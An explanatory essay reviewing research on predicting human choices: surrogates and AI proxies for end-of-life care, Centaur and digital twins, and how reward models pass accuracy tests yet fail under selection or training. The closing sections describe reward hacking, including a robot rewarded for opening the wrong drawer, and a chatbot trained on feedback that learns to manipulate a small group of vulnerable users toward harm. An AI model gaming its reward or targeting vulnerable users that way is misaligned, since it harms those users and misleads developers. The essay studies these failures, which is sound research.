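Other people have to predict some decisions because the person can no longer make them. *PreCare* (Hsu, Chou and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which 42.5% of people needed a decision about life-sustaining treatment in their final days. Of those people, 70.3%, or about three in ten of everyone studied, lacked the capacity to make it.

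Someone else, usually a close relative, must then decide as the patient's surrogate. Under the standard of substituted judgment, surrogates try to make the choice the patient would have made. If nobody knows what that is, they choose what seems best for the patient's welfare.

Researchers have tested surrogates by asking patients which treatments they would want in imaginary medical scenarios, then asking the surrogates to predict the patients' answers. Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed 16 such studies and found that surrogates were right about 68% of the time. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) attributes their errors to stress, bias and too little communication. Surrogates may also project their own hopes and fears onto the patient.

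The relatives' 68% accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how much patients differ. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment in a given scenario, a stranger who always predicted refusal would be right more often than the relatives were, but would be wrong about every patient who wanted the treatment.

This suggests a statistical alternative, the patient preference predictor. In the simplest version, researchers ask many people what they would want in various medical situations and record facts such as their age and health. When a patient can't speak, a program finds the answer that similar people gave most often. A more personal version would also use the patient's medical records, past treatment choices and recorded conversations. If built with a language model, it would be a kind of digital twin. Ahmad expects personal models to do much better than models of whole populations, but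 notes that hospitals have not yet used such systems to make decisions for patients.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) tried a personal version with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had experienced serious illness themselves or in their families. Each participant trained an AI agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, to act as their proxy. They then considered whether they would want doctors to attempt resuscitation if their heart stopped in each of five imaginary situations. These ranged from having a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed about what to do. The participants and their agents agreed 86.7% of the time.

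This is well above 68%, but the two figures are not comparable because the people and scenarios differed. With 15 participants and five scenarios, the study covered at most 75 decisions. Some of the agreement may also reflect the scenarios more than the individuals, since a rule that recommended resuscitation for the treatable infection and advised against it in the final weeks might match many people's answers without any information about them. To show that the agents had learned something personal, researchers would have to compare them with such a rule and with agents trained by other participants. Sim and colleagues aimed instead to find out how people experienced such an agent and what role they might want it to have.

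### Why such predictions are hard to check

An unconscious patient cannot say whether a predictor was right, so researchers compare its predictions with answers people gave earlier, while they were well enough to speak, about situations they could only imagine.

Those answers can change quickly. A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about someone who said nothing during a consultation and then signed a form asking for every available treatment. Shocked relatives kept asking questions afterwards and discovered that the person wanted to die with dignity. The person then signed a new form with a different decision. A prediction that matched the first form would have been counted as correct that morning, even though it no longer matched the person's decision by the end of the day.

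Staff at the same hospital said that most people who came to them had never thought about how they wanted to be treated at the end of life. Many also misunderstood the treatments. For example, people often think a feeding tube through the nose is routine, but it is extremely uncomfortable. Wishes can also change for good reasons. Ahmad describes a patient who first chooses aggressive treatment but comes to prefer comfort as the illness progresses. A model that treats the old answer as current makes what Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error.

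For example, suppose that 80% of patients' earlier yes-or-no answers match what they would choose now, and that a predictor agrees with 85% of the earlier answers. Its accuracy on present wishes could then be anywhere from about 65%, if all its disagreements are with answers that still hold, to about 95%, if they are all with answers that no longer hold.

By the same calculation, relatives who agree with 68% of the earlier answers could be right about anywhere from 48% to 88% of present wishes. The predictor might be much better or much worse than the relatives. A husband may give the "wrong" answer in a study because he knows his wife will change her mind when she becomes ill. Collecting more of the same answers would make the 85% and 68% estimates more precise but would not narrow either range.

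Researchers could ask patients who recover what they would have wanted, but these patients differ from those who don't recover, and knowing that they survived may change their answers. Researchers could also ask people again as their illness progresses. This would show how quickly their answers change, but it would miss the period after they lose the ability to answer.

### Whether to use a predictor

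The main argument for using a predictor is that the alternative is also unreliable. Relatives must often decide under great stress, and some patients have no one to decide for them. Six of Sim and colleagues' 15 participants could not name anyone they trusted to act as their proxy. If a predictor gave even modest evidence of what such a patient wanted, ignoring it could leave a doctor who had never spoken to her to guess.

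A major objection is that some errors are worse than others. Ahmad argues that wrongly recommending against resuscitation is worse than wrongly recommending it, because the first error can't be undone, while doctors and relatives can review a decision to continue treatment. If the first error is nine times as bad as the second, a system should recommend against resuscitation only when the estimated probability that the patient would refuse is at least 90%. An overall accuracy of 86.7% doesn't show whether the system can identify such cases. The right ratio isn't obvious either, since some people dread being kept alive against their wishes more than dying too soon.

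Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Ahmad cites research showing that Black patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. The gap may partly reflect different wishes, but also mistrust of hospitals and poor communication. A predictor trained on these records could treat the results of mistrust as a preference. But forcing it to recommend such orders equally often for both groups could override real differences in what people want.

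People also disagree about why relatives should decide. If relatives have authority only because they know the patient well, a more accurate predictor would have a better claim to it. But many people think families have a role that doesn't depend on this knowledge. Ahmad notes that in Confucian ethics such decisions are usually collective, and that Islamic ethics values consultation between the family, doctors and the patient. On these views, even a perfect prediction of the patient's choice would not be enough to decide what to do.

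A perfect prediction might not settle the decision under substituted judgment either. Suppose a patient would have chosen a feeding tube because she wrongly believed it was comfortable. A perfect predictor would predict that choice. As with Christiano's chess player, predicting what she would do doesn't show which of her choices she would regard as mistakes.

Some uses avoid giving the predictor authority over the decision. Sim and colleagues' participants suggested that an agent could help them work out their wishes while they were still well, defend those wishes in a family dispute, or act as a proxy whose decisions a human must approve. The first use is the easiest to justify, because the person can still correct the agent. Hsu and colleagues built a website that takes this approach, with AI assistants that ask people about their values, answer medical questions and explain the consequences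 of each option. In a study with 12 people, the assistants significantly improved participants' knowledge and their confidence in their decisions. But the participants were choosing for an imagined future, and greater confidence doesn't show that they would make the same choices when that future came.

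## Simulated people that score well on average

Participants in Sim and colleagues' study trained AI proxies for medical decisions. These proxies were digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as one particular person would. Researchers and companies want to use simulated people to test surveys, products and policies. In principle, an observer could also ask a simulated person about a choice the real person has never faced.

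Developers can build such a simulation by fine-tuning a language model, which means continuing its training on records of what people did. They can also leave the model unchanged and prompt it with one person's history, such as her survey answers or an interview transcript, followed by a new question. Researchers usually score fine-tuned models by their log loss on recorded choices. They usually score the prompted models, called twins, by accuracy, which is either the share of answers that match the person's or how close the answers come on a numerical scale. Some researchers also calculate, for each question, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which is high only if the twins differ from one another in the way the people do.

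### Centaur

Centaur is a model meant to predict human behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned it on data from 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, *Nature*, 2025). They turned each participant's session into a text containing the instructions, what the participant saw and every key pressed. In one experiment, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines and saw how many points they won.

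The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on these transcripts. They trained only a set of added parameters, equal in number to 0.15% of the model's original parameters. They counted errors only on the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people chose rather than how experimenters worded their instructions.

They kept back 10% of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log loss on these people's choices was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for cognitive models psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. So Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models about 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one experiment.

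Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. It had been trained on a game about spaceships, and in a version about magic carpets its log loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for a cognitive model. Its training data included no games with three slot machines, and in one of these its log loss was 0.42, against 0.98 for a cognitive model.

In these tests, Centaur predicted a participant's next choice with access to everything she had done so far. Someone who has pressed the same key nine times will probably press it again, whatever her reason. Binz and colleagues therefore also ran what they considered a much stronger test, in which Centaur played through an experiment alone, with its own choices as the history. In one slot-machine game it earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. But *Not Yet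 AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it had to act independently, in tasks including one where participants must adapt their choices as the rewards change.

### Taking away the task

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) asked whether Centaur uses the task at all. As a simple counterfactual probe, they changed the text it received in the four experiments where it had predicted people best. In one of these experiments, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens, pressing J to reject a tree and another key to plant it.

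| Text that Centaur received | Experiments in which it still beat the cognitive models |
|---|---|
| The transcript without its instructions | 4 of 4 |
| The transcript, with the instructions replaced by an order always to output J | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys that the participant pressed | 2 of 4 |

The instruction was to output J and ignore everything else. If participants press J half the time, a model that followed this instruction and gave J a probability of 99% would have a log loss of 2.3, compared with 0.69 for random guessing. Centaur clearly did not follow it, but the wording made some difference, because Centaur's predictions were significantly better with the original instructions in every comparison. Liu and Ding measured only how well the predictions fit people's choices, not how often Centaur's most probable answer stayed the same.

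They concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate her responses, and does not truly understand instructions. The order to output J is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the transcript then shows a participant pressing other keys. A careful human reader would also decide that she was ignoring the order and predict that she would keep doing so. The bare list of keys is stronger evidence. It contains nothing about the task or the points, yet in two experiments Centaur, given only this list, predicted people better than models of the task did.

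Xie and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They found that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the order of people's past choices, and that Centaur underperformed in other tasks once they removed that history.

Those patterns are real features of human behaviour, and a model that uses them deserves its good score. But they are little help in predicting a decisive choice. In the 99-day example, a model that continues the sequence predicts every day correctly until day 100, when it misses the change.

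### What a good fit explains

Other critics doubt that prediction alone can explain why people choose as they do. Bowers and colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has not faced severe tests and behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object that it could learn to fit almost any regular behaviour, including behaviour no human shows. A theory of memory should rule out people who recall things more easily the longer they wait, but Centaur could be trained on transcripts of such people and would probably predict them well.

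A later commentary, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), compares Centaur to someone who reads the beginning of a story about an experiment and guesses how it continues. On this view, Centaur performs the same task, continuing a story, in all 160 of its experiments.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, warn against what they call the ascription fallacy, treating human-like performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms. They gave other language models information about a standard decision game, without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Their objection resembles Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about goals, since very different internal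 processes can produce the same behaviour.

Prediction can still help researchers find explanations. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes an experiment in which people chose between two products using expert ratings. The researchers had a simple rule for how people chose, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. These choices showed that people sometimes trusted one reliable expert over a majority. A revised rule that combined both considerations fitted the data as well as Centaur did, and a human could understand it.

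Centaur's developers have come closest to replying in a larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which uses a new collection of experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is good evidence that Centaur has not merely memorised its training experiments. The objection about past choices remains, because people repeat and alternate their choices in new experiments too.

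The same study tested whether personal information improves language models' predictions. The researchers gave several models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. It may have been this small because the transcripts already showed how each participant had been choosing.

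### Twins of particular people

A digital twin starts with much more information about one person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested such twins in 19 pre-registered studies, committing to their measures in advance. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted with one American's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and much else. The same people then took part in new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and the researchers compared their responses with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

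Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the person's answer and her twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

| Personal information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
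| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The twins' accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly higher than the 0.734 scored by a model with no information about the person. Compared with the 14 demographic facts, the 500 answers did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount. They did improve the correlation, so they helped the twins capture some of the differences between people. But the correlation was only 0.197, which Peng and colleagues point out is about as strong as the link between height and intelligence. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall, and twins built on Centaur did worse than those built on GPT.

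Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins' answers:

- The twins were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer on average to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented.
- They relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still to those of twins that had only the demographic facts.
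- They represented some groups better than others, with higher accuracy for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate political views.
- They had ideological leanings. For example, they were more trusting of other people, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm, than their human counterparts.
- They were too rational and too well informed, and tended to have perfect knowledge where people made mistakes.

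The last distortion had an exception. People often stay with whichever option is preselected, and the twins showed this bias strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because they had learned the published result in training. A researcher who tested twins only on famous experiments would therefore overestimate how well they reproduce human errors.

### How the average answer wins

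Suppose 100 people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to sell their home to pay for a relative's treatment. Ninety answer 5, five answer 0 and five answer 10. One model predicts 5 for everybody. Another uses information about each person but is always off by one point, so it predicts 1 for those who answered 0, 9 for those who answered 10, and either 4 or 6 for the rest.

| | Model that always predicts 5 | Model that knows the individuals |
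|---|---|---|
| Average error, all 100 people | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Average error, the ten people at the extremes | 5 points | 1 point |
| Correlation with people's answers | none | 0.8 |

The model that always predicts 5 has the better accuracy, but it is wrong by half the scale about all ten people with strong views. An adviser who used it would treat someone who would give up her home without hesitation the same way as someone who would never consider it.

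Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found the same pattern in real data. They compared language-model predictions from four public collections, including the one by Peng and colleagues, with a rule that predicts each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. The rule was more accurate in all four, by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

Perhaps people's departures from the average are mostly random, in which case no model could predict them. Ahn and colleagues checked this using 2,057 people who had answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They divided each answer into four parts:

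$$\text{answer} = \text{average for the question} + \text{general tendency} + \text{specific view} + \text{noise}$$

A person's general tendency is how far her answers lie above or below average across all questions, and her specific view is whatever else is stable in her answer to a particular question. Specific views made up 54.8% of the variance around the average, noise 38.8% and general tendencies 6.4%. A person's own earlier answer captured 58% of the variance in specific views, but the language model captured only about a tenth. Most of the variance the model missed therefore came from real and fairly stable differences between people.

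More detailed descriptions of people improved the predictions, but not by much. In the data from Peng and colleagues, the predictions explained 0.1% of the variance around the average with no personal information, 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full set of answers. A simple statistical model explained 9% using the same personal records, although it was also trained on other people's answers to the target questions. The records evidently contained more predictive information than the language model used.

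Fine-tuning on human answers raised the typical spread of the twins' answers from 63% to 93% of the spread in people's answers. After fine-tuning, though, the twins captured less of the specific views of the people they represented.

An average can only be calculated if other people have answered the same question. For a choice nobody has faced before, those answers don't exist, and a language model might be the best predictor available. But the comparison with the average still shows that a high accuracy score is no evidence that a twin captures what is specific to the person.

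### Errors at the extremes

Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, looked directly at people far from the average. They gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a personality questionnaire as each person would. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution.

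GPT-4's average error hid large differences between people. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of the group, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. This group was unusually open, with a median score of 4.25, so a model that guessed high for everyone would do well on average. Two smaller models that saw no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly lower than GPT-4's with the posts. The models in this study are old or small, and newer ones may extract more from what people write, but any model's average error could hide the same problem.

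Newer models also make errors of this kind. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), twins built on several of them tended to guess too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. This happened in every task in a set of 17.

### Where personal information helps

Agents based on long interviews do better. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. In a later revision, they gave the transcripts to Claude Opus 5.5 and asked it to answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each person would.

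| Source of the prediction | Answers that matched the person's |
|---|---|
| The most common answer in the group | 59.3% |
| Agent with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% |
| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the average can't account for this result, because the best of these agents closed two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) also reports strong results for twins of 500 participants in a long-running German survey. The best methods reached 78.8% accuracy and a correlation of 0.59 with people's answers, three times the correlation that Peng and colleagues found. Both measures improved as the twins received more information about each person.

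The most likely explanation for the difference is how closely the new questions resemble what the twin already knows. Kinzinger and Hartmann took their test questions from the same survey as the twins' personal information, whereas Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies. Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview, but a person's account of her life and politics still gives a good deal of information about her views on religion, family and government. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that the language model captured far more of people's specific views on ten policy questions than on 29 others.

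The advantage of having more information about participants disappeared in five economic games that Park and colleagues had them play for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another person. After two weeks, people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21 on average. On the same scale, agents with only demographic facts were off by 0.27, and agents with interviews and surveys by 0.29. The agents' choices also remained closer than real people's to those that would earn the most money.

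Few of these studies come closer to a decisive choice than a game with small payments. Many of Centaur's participants played for points or small bonuses, and most of the twins answered survey questions. One of Zhang and Ma's tasks did involve a serious decision, whether to accept a vaccine. About 45% of people typically refuse it in this scenario, often because harm from acting feels worse to them than harm from doing nothing. Among the twins, the refusal rate ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across five models.

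Even that decision was imaginary. A twin that reproduced someone's survey answers perfectly would also reproduce the gap that Holt and Laury found between imagined and real choices. The 79.5% in Park and colleagues' study measures how consistently people answer a questionnaire, which may be very different from how well their answers predict what they do.

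## Preference and reward models that pass their tests and fail in use

Researchers test a reward model much as they test a digital twin. They give it answers that people or other checks have already judged, and measure how often it gives the better one the higher score, which is called ranking accuracy. But when developers use the scores to select answers or train a language model, the results can depend on answers that had little effect on ranking accuracy. Averages over people can also mislead, because a system can work well for most users and very badly for a few.

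### Why best-of-N depends on the highest scores

The winner's rank $u$ in best-of-N selection has density $Nu^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ answers can win, but only if the other $N-1$ rank below it. If $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at rank $u$, the winner's average quality is

$$V(N)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

Only the order of the scores matters here. Doubling every score would leave $Q$, and therefore $V$, unchanged.

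Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the reward model ranks answers perfectly, so that $Q(u)=u$, except that the 0.1% of answers it scores highest are worthless. The model would still order about 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs correctly.

| Answers drawn (N) | Winner's average quality | Without the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 31 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
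| 1,000 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Drawing more answers improves the result until there are about 31, then makes it worse. With 1,000 answers, the selected answer is worse, on average, than one picked at random.

Gui and colleagues prove a general limit on how much such a fault can matter. Suppose two reward models have the same $Q$ except in the top fraction $\delta$ of scores. The chance that none of the $N$ answers falls in that fraction is $(1-\delta)^N$, and in that case the two models do equally well. The results can therefore differ by at most

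$$|V(N)-V'(N)|\;\le\;(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\left(1-(1-\delta)^N\right)$$

where $r_{\max}-r_{\min}$ is the range of true quality. A fault in the top 0.1% can change the result by at most 1.6% of that range at N = 16, but by up to 63% at N = 1,000. Gui and colleagues call such faults "invisible tails", because a tester is unlikely to notice one before N is around $1/\delta$. They warn against assuming that a curve that is still rising at the largest N tested will go on rising.

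They also prove that more sampling can lower quality only if $Q$ decreases somewhere. If a reward model's higher-ranked answers are always at least as good, on average, as its lower-ranked ones, increasing N never lowers quality, however noisy the scores are.

### What a very high score means

When an answer gets a very high score, either it is very good or the reward model has made a large error in its favour. Which is more likely depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Suppose half of all answers are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and each score is the quality plus a random error. The table gives the chance that an answer with a given score is good, for three common error distributions at their standard scales.

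| Distribution of errors | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 82% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom (very large errors are more common still) | 75% | 60% | 51% |

On a bell curve, an error of 100 is vastly rarer than an error of 99, so a bad answer almost never scores 100. With the t distribution, which is heavy-tailed, the two errors are almost equally common, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of quality. Gui and colleagues prove that, if errors don't depend on quality, best-of-N keeps improving with bell-curve errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With t-distributed errors, it eventually does no better than a random pick.

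Errors often do depend on an answer's quality, and then picking the highest-scoring answer can fail even if the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. A good answer outscores a bad one 67% of the time, but an answer that scores 5 has only a 1.5% chance of being good. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations of this kind, a reward model ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly and still failed under best-of-N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion when it compares the highest-scoring correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect ones. If scores follow a bell curve, more sampling can do harm when the scores of incorrect answers vary widely.

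Heavy-tailed error was first a worry about training. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by KL divergence. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/k\big)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $k$ is the strength of the penalty. Many researchers hoped that staying close to the original model would limit the damage from errors in the scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it need not. If scores are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score that stay arbitrarily close to the original model and are no more useful.

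Suppose one answer in a million scores above 1,000 because of an error. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average score by about a point or more, with a KL divergence of only 0.006 nats. If scores above a million turn up once in a trillion answers, giving them one time in a million raises the average by as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001 nats. The KL penalty is very small because the policy changes so few of its answers.

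Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models behave like this, and the two open ones they examined mostly seemed not to. When one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Putting the highest-scoring string they found into 1% of answers would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers measured the scores, not the errors. Their proof that light-tailed errors are safe also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice.

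### How often selection fails

Gui and colleagues looked for such failures in public data on 13 reward models and five sets of tasks with checkable answers, covering maths, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The data contained 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the highest-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. In the other six, all in coding, they were correct less often.

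In one of those cases, choosing the program that the reward model InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. The textbook pattern, in which quality first rises with the number of candidates (N) and then falls, had clear statistical support in only one of the 65 combinations. In that combination, quality peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 6 points at N = 32. In three others, including the InternLM2-7B case above, quality fell from the start.

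Gui and colleagues expected a measure of quality among the top scores to be especially good at predicting where a limit on N would help. Given a random case where a limit helped and another where it didn't, the measure identifies the right one 98.3% of the time. But ordinary ranking accuracy, which averages over all the scores, does so 97.2% of the time, and the difference could easily be chance. So in these data the usual test also predicted failure at the top well.

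That finding covers only values of N up to 32. At N = 32, a fault in the top 0.1% of scores could change the result by at most 3% of the quality range, so these data can't show whether ranking accuracy would help detect such a fault. There were also few failures, as only nine of the 130 tests (two per combination) clearly benefited from a limit.

The risk may be harder to find without checking any answers. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than guessing in Gui and colleagues' tests, since the spread doesn't show which answers are correct. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a different warning sign that also needs only scores, but it is meant for reward models whose scores already separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

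Larger tests also suggest that benchmark scores predict how well reward models select answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, in most of which a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven other sets of tasks. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average result was 0.87. The benchmark is therefore a good guide to which reward model to use for choosing among a dozen or so answers to similar questions.

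### Why the same scores predict training less well

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similar results. Some of the highest-scoring models helped little because they had been built from a different base model than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

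Part of the explanation may be that wrong scores can affect training in different ways. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simplified language model whose probabilities change gradually as it trains. An answer that scores below the model's current average generally becomes less common, so it usually makes no difference whether its score is slightly too low or far too low. An error can even help when a mediocre answer is much more common than the best one. Training may then settle on the mediocre answer and take a very long time to leave it, which a reward model can prevent by wrongly giving that answer a very low score.

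Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for sufficiently improbable answers have almost no effect on training of a given length. This is consistent with the warnings about best-of-N, because a short period of training mostly reinforces answers the model already gives, whereas selection at N = 1,000 searches for improbable ones.

They used this analysis to design a harm-aware accuracy, which ignores a ranking mistake if all the worse answers score below the language model's average. To test it, they trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the results better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with the results stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The researchers also had to use another reward model as the measure of true quality, so any faults in that model would affect the comparison.

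Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chasing the Tail* that the reward model's accuracy in training matters most among the best answers. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows why. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $k = 0.1$, 63% of the trained model's answers come from what was originally the top tenth, and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth. Average quality rises from 0.50 to 0.90 if the scores are right. Reversing the reward model's ranking of the bottom half lowers the trained model's average by only 0.002, but reversing the top half lowers it to 0.60.

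This calculation assumes that equally good answers always get equal scores. It therefore leaves out the fault that heavy-tailed error produces, in which a few bad answers score far higher than others that are just as bad.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments support the practical advice. They had GPT-4.1 write marking criteria for each prompt and refine them by comparing pairs of answers. They then trained a language model on the resulting scores and measured how often it beat a stronger version of itself on health questions. It won 22.4% of the time when GPT-4.1 had compared one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of excellent ones. GPT-4.1 also judged these comparisons, so the win rates partly measure agreement with its own preferences. But the model's score also improved on a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by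 experts.

### A failure that looks like progress

Training can make a failure more common even if the reward model doesn't give it an extreme score. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model called Robometer that scores images of each attempt. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the drawer above it in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed. When the researchers instead rewarded the robot for completing the task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed.

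Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85.0% of the time. This figure is a weighted average over two kinds of failure, because about 17% of the failures involved the wrong drawer, and in most of the rest the robot achieved very little:

$$0.17\times 0.539+0.83\times 0.914\approx 0.850$$

Robometer was thus only slightly better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. The average did not show this because it included many easy failures.

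The formula for training under a KL penalty explains why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. Under mild training, any kind of outcome that scores above the overall average becomes more common, even if successes score higher. Successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts. As a rough check, if every attempt got the average score for its kind, the formula with $k = 0.5$ would turn the original rates into 30% successes and 23% wrong-drawer failures. The measured rates after training were 27% and 25%.

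Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict, before training, what would happen in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it eliminated them. The rule was right in all nine sets of experiments, seven of which they had predicted in advance. The drawer failure also occurred on a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer and 24.2% afterwards.

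They also found a fix. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction hadn't mentioned back where it had started, and had Robometer score images of the altered scene. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, so training no longer encouraged it.

The check needs only a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, while a single training run uses about 5,000. But somebody has to sort those attempts into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures. This is easy with drawers, because anyone can see when the wrong one is open. Sorting answers to a person who asks whether to leave a marriage would be much harder. Nor can anyone check for a category nobody has thought of.

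### When the fault affects only a few people

Best-of-N and heavy-tailed error involve extreme scores. The robot's failures were common and had high but unremarkable scores. None of these experiments tested a rare, high-stakes situation. The failures Gui and colleagues reported, for example, happened on ordinary programming exercises.

A system can fail in rare, serious situations without any extreme scores. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users are easily led and want encouragement to do something harmful. At first the chatbot refuses, and these users approve of 20% of its answers, while other users approve of 60%. The chatbot then learns to encourage the 2%, who now approve of 90% of its answers, and treats everyone else as before. Overall approval rises from 59.2% to 60.6%, so a developer comparing the two versions would see a small improvement.

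Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in simulation that training can produce this result. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In one set of conversations, it played a therapist to simulated users who were tempted by things like drugs, theft or violence. Another language model generated the users' approval or disapproval, and the researchers repeatedly trained Llama on this feedback.

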